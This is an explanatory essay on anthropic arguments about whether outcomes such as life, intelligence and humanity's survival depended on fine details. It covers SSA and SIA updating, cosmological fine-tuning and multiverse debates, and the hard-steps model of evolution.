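# Anthropic arguments that the world's outcomes depend on fine details

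## What is a high-sensitivity world, and how could our existence be evidence that we live in one?

In an anthropic argument, people treat a fact about themselves as evidence about the world. The fact may be that they exist, that their kind has survived, or that they live at one time rather than another. The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974, and physicists and philosophers have since applied such reasoning mainly to cosmology, for instance to ask why the constants of physics permit life. A smaller group of these arguments concerns how much outcomes depend on small details. Life took hold on Earth, for example, and humanity came through the Cold War without a nuclear exchange. Tiny differences might have changed these outcomes, or perhaps nothing small could have mattered. Some writers hold that our existence is evidence about which is true.

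A high-sensitivity world is one in which a small change in conditions or actions would change a large outcome, such as whether humanity survives. In a robust world, no small change would alter the large outcome, whether good or bad. Neither term is standard, and people who write on these questions speak of luck, fragility, fine-tuning or contingency. A robust world need not be safe. If an asteroid the size of a small moon were due to hit the Earth next month, the world would be robust because no small change made now would save anyone. A world can also be sensitive in one respect and robust in another. Small disturbances today will alter the weather in Paris on a given day next July, but they will not make July colder than January.

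### Four claims that writers run together

The claim that the world is finely balanced can mean that our past survival was lucky, that the world is fragile now, that our choices can greatly affect the outcome, or that the outcome differs between branches. Each of these can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Survival was lucky if it had a low probability beforehand. The usual examples are nuclear close calls, and Sandberg lists several in *Observer selection effects*. In November 1979, someone mistakenly inserted a training tape into the computer that ran the US early warning program. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov departed from protocol and so kept a false alarm from escalating. Any such list would omit catastrophes that left no observers. This gap is called the anthropic shadow, and *Against Anthropic Shadow*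 disputes its importance. But an outcome can be lucky without being sensitive to small changes in the world. Suppose a man's life depends on whether some digit of pi, unknown to him, is even. He is lucky if he lives, yet no small change in the world would have changed the digit.

A world is fragile if a small push today would set off a catastrophe, whether or not it needed luck to survive the past. Someone who drove home drunk last night was lucky, but he is in no danger from the road while he is in bed this morning. Conversely, a country may have had a perfectly safe century but be fragile now because it connected its missiles to a faulty sensor last week.

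Leverage is sensitivity that someone can foresee and use to steer the outcome. Many practical arguments depend on it. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, identifies it as the empirical half of the case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The case requires that we can improve, in expectation, the lives of a very large number of future people. Sensitivity alone does not give us that ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy characterises chaotic behaviour by its "sensitivity to the tiniest changes in initial conditions" and its seeming randomness. It also counts chaotic systems as deterministic, so their unpredictability does not come from any gap in the laws. A proof that history is chaotic would show that every action is momentous, but not which actions to choose. If the track of a hurricane next year depends on whether someone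 opens a window this afternoon, then opening the window may save a city or destroy one. Nobody can tell which, so nobody has a reason to open it or to leave it shut.

Social scientists have a similar problem with the word "contingency". *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* collects uses that range from chance and unpredictability to free will and human agency.

The claim about branches relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, also called the Everett interpretation. It holds that every possible result of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of history. All of these branches exist, so saying that the outcome differs between them means that humanity survives in some and dies in others. This is different from not knowing what will happen. One writer in the exchange *My probability that humanity will survive AI research is at least .01* says his hope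 rests mainly on the limits of his own ability to predict. He points out that a process already in motion might reliably kill us, or reliably save us, in essentially all future branches. In that case, he would be uncertain about the outcome even though it is the same in essentially every branch.

Most of these arguments also work with planets in place of branches, but variation between planets is a sign of sensitivity only if the planets started out nearly alike. Branches that split recently differ only in tiny ways, so if humanity's fate differs between them, something tiny must have decided it. But life may survive on some planets and not on others because some are twice as large or orbit a calmer star, in which case each planet's fate may be perfectly robust to small changes.

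### Odds, nets and observers

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence on one hypothesis ÷ its probability on the other)

The quotient in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For example, suppose a game show flips a coin to assign each contestant to an easier challenge, which half of them get through, or a harder one, which a third get through. A contestant starts with even odds of facing either challenge. If she gets through, the likelihood ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/3, so the odds become 3 to 2 that she faced the easier one. Counting people gives the same odds, because if six people face each challenge, three get through the easier one and two get through the harder one.

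The example comes from a comment on a post by Stuart Armstrong, *Anthropics made easy?*, who had asked seven people whether humanity's survival of the Cold War is evidence that the Cold War was less dangerous. Five of them got it wrong. The answer is yes, for the same reason as on the game show: survival was more probable if the danger was small. What misleads people, Armstrong thinks, is a true sentence, namely that anyone who discusses the matter has survived, however dangerous the war was. That sentence gives the probability of survival once the discussion is under way. The question was about the probability of danger, given survival. (He has since marked the theory in the rest of his post as obsolete, and it returns below.)

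Sometimes, however, the way we get evidence does make it uninformative. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, Nick Bostrom uses an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. You catch a hundred fish, all more than six inches long. If your net catches fish of all sizes, this is excellent evidence that the pond holds few small ones, since the probability of such a catch would be about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> if half the fish were small. But if the net lets everything under six inches slip through, the same catch was certain whatever the pond contains, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

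An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because someone had to exist to have the evidence. For example, the fact that intelligent life arose on Earth does not show that it arises on most planets like Earth. However rare intelligent life is, those who look into the question will find that it arose on their own planet, so the finding does not distinguish between "common" and "rare". Bostrom adds the condition that life must have been likely to arise somewhere on both hypotheses. If a hypothesis implies that there would probably have been no observers anywhere, the existence of an observer is evidence against it. The argument for sensitivity depends on this condition.

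Anthropic reasoning takes into account observation selection effects and one's own place among observers. Philosophers have proposed two main rules for it, one of which requires a reference class, the set of observers from which you reason as if you had been randomly drawn. Carlsmith gives an example in which the choice of class changes the odds. God tosses a fair coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees if it lands heads, or ten humans if it lands tails. You find that you are human. If your reference class includes chimpanzees, you had only a one-in-ten chance of being human on heads, so the odds become 10 to 1 in favor of tails. If it excludes them, the odds stay even. Philosophers still disagree about how to choose the class.

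Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class in the actual world. Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people are created, one on heads and two on tails, and you are one of them. Everyone wakes in an identical room whichever way the coin lands, so under SSA you learn nothing about the coin from waking in one, and the odds stay even.

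Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should give a possible world more credence, or degree of belief, in proportion to how many observers in your situation it contains. In the same example, tails puts two people in your situation and heads puts only one, so on SIA you should think tails twice as likely as heads.

Carlsmith expresses the difference between SIA and SSA in formulas. Let n be the number of observers in your situation in a given possible world, and r the number in your reference class there. On SIA, you multiply each world's prior probability by n, and on SSA, by n/r. You then rescale the results so they add up to 1.

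### A robust danger and a sensitive one

Suppose there are a thousand planets that differ only in fine details, each with one inhabitant to keep the counting simple. All of them face the same danger. Any danger would do, but let's say every planet has begun to burn a new fuel.

On the robust hypothesis, the fumes are either deadly on every planet or harmless on every planet, because the chemistry is the same everywhere. There is a 0.9 probability that they are deadly and everyone dies, and a 0.1 probability that they are harmless and everyone survives. On the sensitive hypothesis, whether the fumes kill a planet's inhabitants depends on small local accidents, such as the wind on a particular morning, and exactly 100 of the 1,000 planets survive. You initially consider the two hypotheses equally likely. Then the danger passes, and you are still alive.

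Ordinary updating leaves the odds even. On the robust hypothesis, your planet survives with probability 0.1, the chance that the fumes are harmless. The probability is also 0.1 on the sensitive hypothesis, because one planet in ten survives and you had no reason beforehand to think yours had better or worse chances than the others. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1. Your survival is strong evidence about the chemistry if the robust hypothesis is true, but it doesn't favor either hypothesis.

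To apply the anthropic rules, we split the robust hypothesis into its two cases, which gives three possible worlds. The table lists the weight of each after you find yourself alive.

| Possible world | Prior | Survivors | SIA (prior × survivors) | SSA over all 1,000 inhabitants | SSA over survivors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, everyone dies | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust, everyone survives | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
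| Sensitive | 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Odds, sensitive to robust | 1 to 1 | | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

On SIA, the robust world in which everyone survives has ten times as many people in your situation as the sensitive world, but a tenth of the prior probability, so the two worlds end up equally likely. SSA gives the same answer if the reference class contains everyone who faced the danger, including those who died. Survivors make up a tenth of that class in the sensitive world, and multiplying its prior of 0.50 by a tenth gives 0.05, the same as the robust world's prior.

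The two hypotheses are no longer tied in the last column, where the reference class contains only survivors. In any world with survivors, everyone in that class is in your situation, so the factor n/r is 1 in both remaining worlds. Your survival rules out the world in which everyone dies, which removes nine tenths of the robust hypothesis's probability and none of the sensitive hypothesis's. The odds become 0.50 to 0.05, or 10 to 1, and your credence in the sensitive hypothesis rises from a half to about 91 per cent.

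You reach the same figure without SSA if you describe your evidence as "some survivors exist" instead of "I survived". The probability that some survivors exist is 0.1 on the robust hypothesis and 1 on the sensitive one. Armstrong proposed a similar rule in the obsolete part of his post, where he updated on the fact that a being like oneself exists somewhere in the universe.

This survivors-only calculation has some odd properties. It supports sensitivity more strongly when the danger is deadlier. If exactly one planet in a hundred survived on the sensitive hypothesis, while on the robust hypothesis all the planets shared a single one-in-a-hundred chance of surviving together, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favor of sensitivity. The result also depends on how many other planets there really are. If each planet instead survives independently with probability 0.1 on the sensitive hypothesis,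 and all survive together with probability 0.1 on the robust one, then with only one planet the probability of any survivors is the same on both hypotheses and the odds are even. With ten planets, that probability is about 0.65 on the sensitive hypothesis but still 0.1 on the robust one, so the odds are 6.5 to 1. With fifty, they are close to 10 to 1. Only planets or branches that actually exist count towards these numbers, not histories that could have happened but did not.

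### Reasons to distrust the larger number, and what can be said for it

The sensitive hypothesis guaranteed that somebody would survive, but it didn't make any particular person more likely to survive. Treating that guarantee as if it applied to oneself looks like a clear error, and outside matters of life and death it certainly is one.

In Carlsmith's example of the coloured jackets, God tosses a coin and creates ten people either way. On heads, he gives one of them a red jacket and the other nine blue ones; on tails, he gives all ten red ones. If you find that yours is red, you should favour tails by 10 to 1, and both SIA and SSA (with all ten people in the reference class) imply this. But someone wears red however the coin lands, so a person who updated only on "someone has a red jacket", or who took only the people in red as the reference class, would stay at even odds.

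The same habit would prevent astronomers from testing their theories. In *Anthropic Principles* Bostrom considers a universe so large and random that every possible human observation occurs somewhere in it, even if only in a brain formed by a random fluctuation. One theory predicts that the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, the value astronomers measure, and a rival predicts 3.1. Under both theories, somebody records 2.7. If the evidence is merely that somebody does, no measurement could decide between them. Bostrom introduced SSA partly to solve this problem.

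A version of the problem is familiar to philosophers of quantum mechanics. *Probability in the Everett World* discusses what the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls "Naive Conditionalization". If many worlds is true, every possible result of a measurement occurs on some branch, so an incautious observer could count any result as evidence for many worlds over theories that gave that result a probability below 1. A variant of the thousand planets, with harmless lamps in place of the fumes, shows what is wrong with this reasoning. On the robust hypothesis, the lamps are all red with probability 0.1 and otherwise all blue. On the sensitive hypothesis, a hundred are red and nine hundred are blue. Someone who sees red and reasons only that "somebody sees red" would count this as favouring the sensitive hypothesis by 10 to 1. Someone who sees blue would, by the same reasoning, count it as favouring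 the sensitive hypothesis by 10 to 9. Since both colours support the same conclusion, the inhabitants could have drawn it before they switched the lamps on, so the lamps are no evidence for it.

There is also a betting argument against the survivors-only calculation. Before the danger, a man accepts a bet that lapses if he dies. He wins £1 if the robust hypothesis is true and loses £1 if the sensitive one is, which is fair because he is equally likely to survive on either. After surviving, he does the survivors-only calculation and gladly takes a second bet, which wins him 50p if the sensitive hypothesis is true and loses him £2 if the robust one is. Together, the bets lose him £1 if the robust hypothesis is true and 50p if the sensitive one is, so he loses money either way. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* uses an argument of this type for an agent whose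 world branches, and concludes that he should update just as he would in a world of ordinary chance.

Some critics dispute that conclusion for branches. *One world versus many* (2009) describes a branching world in which a machine repeatedly writes 0 or 1, both results occur each time, and the branches have no weights. The inhabitants wrongly believe that there are weights and try to learn them from their records. Those who have seen seven tenths zeros conclude that zero has a weight of 0.7, those who have seen two tenths conclude 0.2, and each group finds its own theory equally well confirmed. If this is right, people may not be able to infer from a tenth of the branches surviving that their own chance of survival was a tenth. The even odds would then have less support for branches, but no less for planets.

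Miller and Turchin, in *Quantum Immortality*, give a puzzle in which both ways of updating seem to apply. A man guesses the tenth digit of pi and goes to sleep. Seven quantum coins are tossed during the night, and he will wake only if his guess is right or all seven land heads. His guess is right in every branch or in none, while all seven coins land heads in one branch in 128. If he wakes, ordinary updating puts the odds that he guessed correctly at 0.1 to 0.9/128, or about 14 to 1. If his evidence is only that some branch contains a survivor, he has learned nothing, since some branch was certain to contain one, and the odds are still 1 to 9. Miller and Turchin find the ordinary answer paradoxical for a believer in quantum immortality, the idea that one should always expect to find oneself in a branch where one lives. Such a man is sure he will wake, so it seems he should trust his guess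 before he goes to sleep. But the paradox depends on that certainty. Someone who gives himself an 11 per cent chance of waking, as the set-up implies, can consistently put 10 per cent on his guess at night and 93 per cent after he wakes.

So "somebody observes this" does not work as a general account of evidence. The defender of the larger number has to say that death is different from a blue lamp, because the people who would have seen the other result are not there to see it. Some writers reason this way about real dangers. *Nuclear fine tuning* argues that if the existence of many worlds undermines the inference from a life-friendly universe to God, it equally undermines the inference from the absence of a nuclear catastrophe to a low risk of one. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that the question hardly arises when every hypothesis has everyone living or everyone dying together,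 because "I survived" and "somebody survived" are then true in the same worlds. The two statements differ only if some hypothesis says that some people survive and others die, as the sensitive hypothesis always does.

The defender's position is weak for a danger like the fumes. The nine hundred victims were people with the same prospects as the survivors, and it is hard to see why dying should exclude them from the class of people one might have been. The position is much stronger when failure means that nobody ever existed. Suppose the thousand planets start out lifeless. On one hypothesis, life starts on all of them or none, and on the sensitive hypothesis, it starts on exactly a hundred. A planet where life never starts has no inhabitants to exclude, so SSA favors the sensitive hypothesis 10 to 1 even when the reference class includes every observer who ever exists. SIA still gives even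 odds. Whether our existence is evidence of a high-sensitivity world therefore depends on when, if ever, the survivors-only calculation is right, and it is most likely to be right for the origin of life.

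## Does our existence show that life and intelligence depended on fine details?

Physicists can calculate whether small changes in the laws of nature would matter, so they do not need an anthropic argument to find out. The Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity, contains about twenty numbers that it does not explain. Physicists measure these numbers and put them into the equations, but they can also put in different numbers and work out what sort of universe would result.

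Roush (2003), in *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles*, calls a universe fine-tuned for a feature if the feature is significant and the universe's unexplained numbers or starting conditions allow it, but slightly different ones would not. A universe fine-tuned for life is therefore a high-sensitivity world with respect to its constants. Calling a universe fine-tuned does not imply that anyone tuned it.

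Her main example is stable atomic nuclei, without which there would be no planets or stars. She reports that stable nuclei require the electron's mass to almost exactly equal the difference between the masses of the neutron and the proton. Her other example is the strong force, which holds nuclei together against the electrical repulsion of their protons. If it were half as strong, most nuclei would be unstable.

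These margins are wider than the word "fine" suggests. Halving a force is not a tiny change. If the proton's mass is 1, the electron's mass is about 0.0005 and the difference between the neutron's and proton's masses is about 0.0014. Those two numbers are close together compared with the proton's mass, but the second is more than twice the first. The tuning looks fine only relative to the range of values that the electron's mass might have had. Wilczek, in *Enlightenment, Knowledge, Ignorance, Temptation*, gives a reason to think this range is wide: the "natural" scale for such masses in the Standard Model is about half a million times the electron's actual mass. The values that permit stable nuclei would be a very small part of a range that wide.

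Some writers also estimate how probable a universe like ours was. Roush quotes an estimate by the physicist Lee Smolin that random settings would produce a universe reasonably like ours about once in 10<sup>229</sup> tries. Such a figure depends on assuming how likely each setting was, and nobody has observed a sample of universes to base that assumption on. Koberinski, Falck and Smeenk (2023), in *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant*, argue that appeals to probability across many universes lack the justification that more modest assumptions in cosmology have. The claim that life depended on the settings is better supported than the claim that those settings were improbable, since one can show that a heavier electron would have prevented life without knowing how likely a heavier electron was.

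Even the sensitivity might be temporary. Roush regards fine-tuning as a gap in current physics. A deeper theory could close that gap by showing why the electron must have the mass it has. The constants would then be like the digit of pi on which a man's life depended. Life would still require those values, but no change in conditions could have altered them.

An observation selection effect explains only why the values we measure lie in the range that permits observers, and only if other values occur somewhere else. It does not make that range narrow, and it cannot explain numbers that life does not depend on. One such number, theta, governs whether the strong force treats a process and its mirror image alike. Wilczek doubts that life needs theta to be smaller than about 0.1, yet experiments show that it is below about 10<sup>-9</sup>. Similarly, protons last at least 10<sup>40</sup> seconds,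 although the universe is only about 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old and life could presumably exist with much shorter-lived ones. Selection cannot explain either fact, but it might explain the electron's mass or the cosmological constant (the energy of empty space), because life does depend on those.

### The firing squad and the casino

The philosopher John Leslie compared our situation to a prisoner's before a firing squad. Fifty marksmen fire, and all miss. The prisoner could tell himself that if they had not all missed, he would not be there to wonder about it. This is true, but he would be foolish to leave it at that. Suppose a marksman who is trying to hit him misses one time in ten, so the probability that all fifty miss by accident is 10<sup>-50</sup>. If he had previously thought there was one chance in a million that the squad had agreed to miss, he should now favour that explanation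 by 10<sup>44</sup> to 1.

Leslie concluded that the life-permitting constants also call for an explanation, and that the candidates are a designer or a great many universes. The analogy supports a designer better than it supports many universes. An agreement to miss would make it likely that this prisoner survives. A great many executions elsewhere would make it likely that some prisoner survives, but they would not improve this one's chances, so his survival is no evidence that they took place.

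In *The inverse gambler's fallacy*, Hacking (1987) describes a visitor who walks into a casino, sees a player roll a double six, and concludes that the player must have been rolling for a long time. This is a mistake because earlier rolls have no effect on this one. According to an article in Scientific American, Hacking made this criticism of the physicist John Wheeler's idea that our universe is the latest in a long sequence, and others later extended it to every inference from fine-tuning to many universes.

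The philosopher Roger White pointed out that people who infer many universes mistakenly replace the specific fact that this universe permits life with the weaker fact that some universe does. *Why the Multiverse Can’t Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022) gives the example of Jane, who learns that her mother's IVF doctor rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg and went ahead only because he got five sixes. The probability of that was 1 in 7,776. If a million other doctors had been rolling dice too, some of them would almost certainly have got five sixes, but the probability that Jane's doctor did so would be the same. She therefore has no reason to believe that other doctors were rolling dice. The 10 to 1 odds in the example of the fumes came from the same kind of swap, between "I survived" and "some survivors exist".

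Goff presses the charge in *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, but lists Leslie, J. J. C. Smart, Derek Parfit and Darren Bradley among the philosophers who have defended the inference. Bostrom (2002) also denies that it commits the fallacy. Defenders usually change the casino story. Suppose the doorman keeps the visitor outside until somebody, at any table, rolls a double six, and then takes him straight to that table. If he is let in within a minute of arriving, he can reasonably infer that there are many tables. Defenders say we are like this visitor because we could only have found ourselves in a universe that permits life. Critics reply that the visitor was already waiting at the door, ready to go to whichever table succeeded, whereas nobody was waiting outside the universes. If we could have existed only in this one, other universes gave us no further chances to exist.

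To illustrate the dispute, suppose each universe has a one-in-a-million chance of permitting life, and that there is one universe under one theory and ten million under another.

- On White's view, the evidence is that this universe permits life. That has a probability of one in a million on both theories, so the odds do not move.
- Under SSA, with all observers in the reference class, every observer in either theory sees a universe that permits life, so what counts is whether there are any observers. The probability is one in a million with one universe and more than 0.9999 with ten million, which favours many universes by nearly a million to 1.
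- Under SIA, the theory with ten million universes gains by ten million to 1, because it leads one to expect ten million times as many observers. But it would gain by exactly as much if every universe permitted life. On SIA, then, the fine-tuning is not what supports the many universes.

None of these answers changes what would happen if the electron were heavier. But if there are enough universes with enough variety, life was bound to arise somewhere, even though life in this universe still depended on its constants. Whether there is one universe or many, nobody can use this sensitivity to influence outcomes, since nobody can adjust the electron's mass.

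### How hard steps would look from the inside

Biology has no equation whose numbers we could change, so nobody can calculate how often a planet like the early Earth produces a living cell, or how often cells lead to intelligent life. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) found published estimates and models that span a hundred orders of magnitude. People have therefore looked for indirect evidence, and the best-known argument is based on when humans appeared.

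Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. The Sun will burn steadily for about ten billion years, and intelligent observers appeared on Earth roughly halfway through. Carter thought this was a coincidence, because the pace of evolution has nothing directly to do with the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically took far less time than a star lasts, we should have expected to find ourselves beside a much younger Sun. It would be odd if the two times happened to match. But if intelligence typically takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and those that do must produce it before their star gives out. Observers would then probably appear after a large part of the available time had passed, as we did.

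Carter supposed that a few steps in evolution account for the delay. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he calls a step hard if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. Given many planets that are alike in every relevant way, a hard step will happen on very few of them, and only because of some accident, perhaps a single mutation or one cell swallowing another. If the model is right, we live in a high-sensitivity world with respect to the origin of intelligence.

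The model has a surprising consequence. Let T be the length of time for which a planet is habitable, and suppose that n hard steps must happen in order. Once its turn comes, step i happens at a constant rate λ<sub>i</sub>, so that it takes 1/λ<sub>i</sub> years on average. The probability density for the steps to occur at times x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, and so on up to x<sub>n</sub> is then a product with one factor for each step:

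λ<sub>i</sub> × exp(−λ<sub>i</sub> × the time that step i took)

If every step is hard, each 1/λ<sub>i</sub> is far longer than T. For any times that fit into the window, each exponent is then close to zero, so each exponential is close to 1 and the density is almost exactly λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> × … × λ<sub>n</sub>. All timetables that fit into the window are therefore almost equally probable.

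Once we know that all n steps were finished within the available time T, their timing no longer depends on their rates. The times are distributed like n points thrown at random onto a line of length T and then numbered from left to right. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, and by symmetry each piece has an average length of T/(n + 1). The mth step therefore comes on average at mT/(n + 1), as Watson (2025) states in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. The time left after the last step is on average T/(n + 1).

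For example, suppose there are two steps, one of which takes 100 times as long as the window on average and the other 10,000 times as long. Only about one planet in two million gets through both. On those planets, each step takes about a third of the window, even though one is a hundred times harder, because a planet gets through a hard step only by luck, and the luck is as likely to come early as late. Observers on such a planet could not tell from the dates in their fossil record which step had been harder.

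The time Earth has left as a habitable planet gives an estimate of the number of steps. If Earth is habitable for 5 billion years in all and has 1 billion left, then setting the expected time left, 5/(n + 1), equal to 1 gives n = 4, with the steps expected at 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion years. Carter first took the Sun's whole ten-billion-year life as the window, which suggested only one or two steps. Later climate models indicated that the brightening Sun will end complex life in about a billion years, and the estimates went up. Watson arrived at four in earlier work and Carter at five or six.

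These are all loose estimates, because random points can fall anywhere. If 1 billion years remain out of 5 billion, four steps fit the date only about twice as well as one step, and twelve steps fit it about as well as one.

### Were there any hard steps?

The calculation shows what we would see if there were hard steps, but not whether there were any. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to settle that by using the fossil record to estimate the rates of up to four transitions: the origin of life, of complex (eukaryotic) cells, of sexual reproduction, and of intelligence. They gave equal prior probability to every order of magnitude for the average time each transition takes, from a few minutes to ten billion billion years. They then updated on the dates of the transitions, correcting for the fact that nobody would be here to examine the record unless every transition had happened in time.

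In their model with two transitions, life and intelligence, the prior probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence was 42 per cent. The fossil dates reduced this to 2.6 per cent. With all four transitions, the probability fell from 18 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

These results depend on the prior as well as the dates. The dates are strong evidence against quick transitions, since one that took a billion years probably does not take a hundred million on average. But they don't count against slow ones, because survivors would see the same dates whether a transition takes a trillion years on average or a trillion trillion. The prior therefore determines how much probability goes to extreme slowness. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this, and calculate how far they would have to lower the prior's upper limit on average transition times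 to reverse the result. With two transitions, a limit of about 63 billion years would leave half the final probability on rates that give intelligence better than a 1 per cent chance. They consider such limits unreasonably strict, since a transition that needs one exact combination of many parts can easily take an extremely long time, and each additional part with two possible states doubles the wait.

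People often cite the early start of life on Earth, perhaps within half a billion years, as evidence that life begins easily. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) re-examine this argument in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* and find that the early date does not rule out a very low rate of life beginning. By their formula, the date alone favours the best-fitting rate over an arbitrarily low one by only about 3 to 1, if life began after 0.5 billion years and we look back from 4.5 billion. Some earlier authors found much stronger evidence, but mainly because their priors unintentionally favoured high rates.

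Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. The main reason to think a transition was improbable is that it seems to have happened only once, but they give several other possible explanations for this.

Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out. About a billion years ago or more, an ancestor of today's plants and algae took in a photosynthetic bacterium, which became the chloroplast. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium only about a hundred million years ago. If the three known photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would almost certainly not know that it had happened twice.

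Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have kept out others by occupying the available niche, or it may have destroyed the conditions it had needed itself. For instance, the oxygen that photosynthesis put into the air would prevent life from starting again in the way it first did. In either case, the transition might have been very likely even though it happened only once.

Mills and colleagues suggest that humans arrived so late because the Earth had only then become fit for them. Complex animals need a good deal of oxygen, which took billions of years to build up. On this view, evolution was delayed more by the wait for suitable conditions than by the wait for unlikely events, and most planets with a similar geology might produce something comparable on a similar schedule, unless their climate failed first. The emergence of intelligent life would then depend much less on fine details.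 They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

Watson combines the two explanations. He accepts hard steps but adds the delays that followed them, about half a billion years between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the oxygenation of the air, and more than a billion between the first complex cells and the rise of animals. His version of the model suggests two or three hard steps. As a rough calculation, if fixed delays take up 1.5 of the 5 billion years, only 3.5 billion are left for the hard steps, and 3.5/(n + 1) = 1 gives n = 2.5.

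Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested a version in which the last transitions became possible only after oxygen rose. This version gave more weight to fast rates but still put over 60 per cent of the probability on rates at which fewer than one planet in a trillion would produce intelligence. That result again comes mostly from the prior. Waiting for oxygen makes hard steps unnecessary, but it is not evidence that there were none.

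The regular spacing of the candidate steps gives the model little support, though its defenders sometimes cite it and Mills and colleagues acknowledge it as a point in the model's favour. The gaps between the five most popular candidates range from about 0.5 to at most 1.4 billion years. Five points placed at random in 5 billion years would leave four gaps between them, the shortest averaging about 0.2 billion years and the longest about 1.7 billion, so the record is, if anything, more even than the model predicts. Researchers have also used good spacing as a criterion for choosing the candidates, which makes the even spacing unsurprising.

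A transition that our existence did not require would be better evidence. If biologists found a second, independent origin of life, on Mars or somewhere unexplored on Earth, it would show that life does not start only by an extraordinary fluke, because our existence would not have guaranteed that second origin. Red dwarf stars offer another test. They last about a hundred times as long as the Sun, and the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available, so with four steps a planet there would have about a hundred million times Earth's chance. If such planets were otherwise as suitable as ours, nearly all observers should live on them. Since we do not, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that some other factor makes red dwarfs less habitable by more than ten thousand times. If astronomers find that these planets are about as habitable as Earth, that would be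 strong evidence against the hard-steps model.

### How hard was intelligence for evolution?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence became interested in these questions because of an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. They argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too, and before very long.

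Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the argument assumes evolution did not need extraordinary luck. They compare two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life follow it. In Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, and only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life develops human-level intelligence. In this report's terms, intelligence is robust in the first scenario and depends on fine details in the second. Because of the selection effect, we cannot tell which scenario we are in merely from the fact that evolution produced us.

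The difference matters for anyone who hopes to create intelligence by re-running evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating all the nervous systems on Earth over a billion years, in a single year of computing, would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10<sup>16</sup>. These figures are for one planet, and if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, we should expect to simulate about a million planets. Engineers can avoid much of evolution's waste, for example by not evolving immune systems, and they need not imitate evolution at all. A design that is hard for blind search to find may be easy for people to find, or the reverse. So even if we knew how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, we would only partly know how hard it is to build.

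Whether our existence favours Non-hard Intelligence depends on the anthropic rule. Under SIA it does, by a factor of about 10<sup>1000</sup>, because that scenario contains so many more people in our situation. Shulman and Bostrom note that this argument uses almost no biological evidence, which some people will find objectionable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that SIA would overturn their result, but are reluctant to adopt it because it would also favour almost any bizarre theory that posits enough observers.

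On SSA, if the reference class contains only beings like us, how strongly our existence counts against Hard Intelligence depends on the size of the universe. If Hard Intelligence is true, a universe with 10<sup>24</sup> stars almost certainly contains no observers, so our existence all but refutes it. In an infinite universe, both scenarios guarantee observers, so our existence is no evidence either way and one has to examine the details of evolution.

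Brewer and colleagues reach much the same answer by a rule that they call Full Indexical Conditioning. A reasoner named Alice takes as her evidence that someone with exactly her memories exists, and that she is the one who was picked out from among all observers. Suppose there are N planets, each of which has a probability q of producing observers, and that any given observer has a minute probability ε of matching Alice in every detail. If there are M observers, then Alice exists with a probability of about Mε, and given that she exists, she is the one picked with probability 1/M. The Ms cancel, so large populations get no bonus. What remains is

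ε × (1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>)

which is ε times the probability that anyone exists at all. Alice can therefore rule out values of q much smaller than 1/N, and she learns almost nothing else. If she used only the fact that she exists, she would become nearly certain that life is common without having looked at a single planet.

For the thousand lifeless planets described earlier, the formula gives the same result as SSA, favouring sensitivity by 10 to 1. This advantage comes entirely from the nine-in-ten chance of a lifeless universe under the robust hypothesis. Our existence rules out that universe but is not evidence against one in which life starts easily everywhere, so someone who had never taken the lifeless universe seriously would have no reason to move towards sensitivity.

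Brewer and colleagues claim that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions, as long as the class is large enough for the question. They imagine that Alice has spent her life in a cell and knows only that she was born in Wales. This should raise her estimate of the Welsh share of the combined population of Wales and the United States. Enlarging the class to include the rest of Britain and North America changes her formula but not what she learns about that share. They conclude that we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether, for example, ants are conscious.

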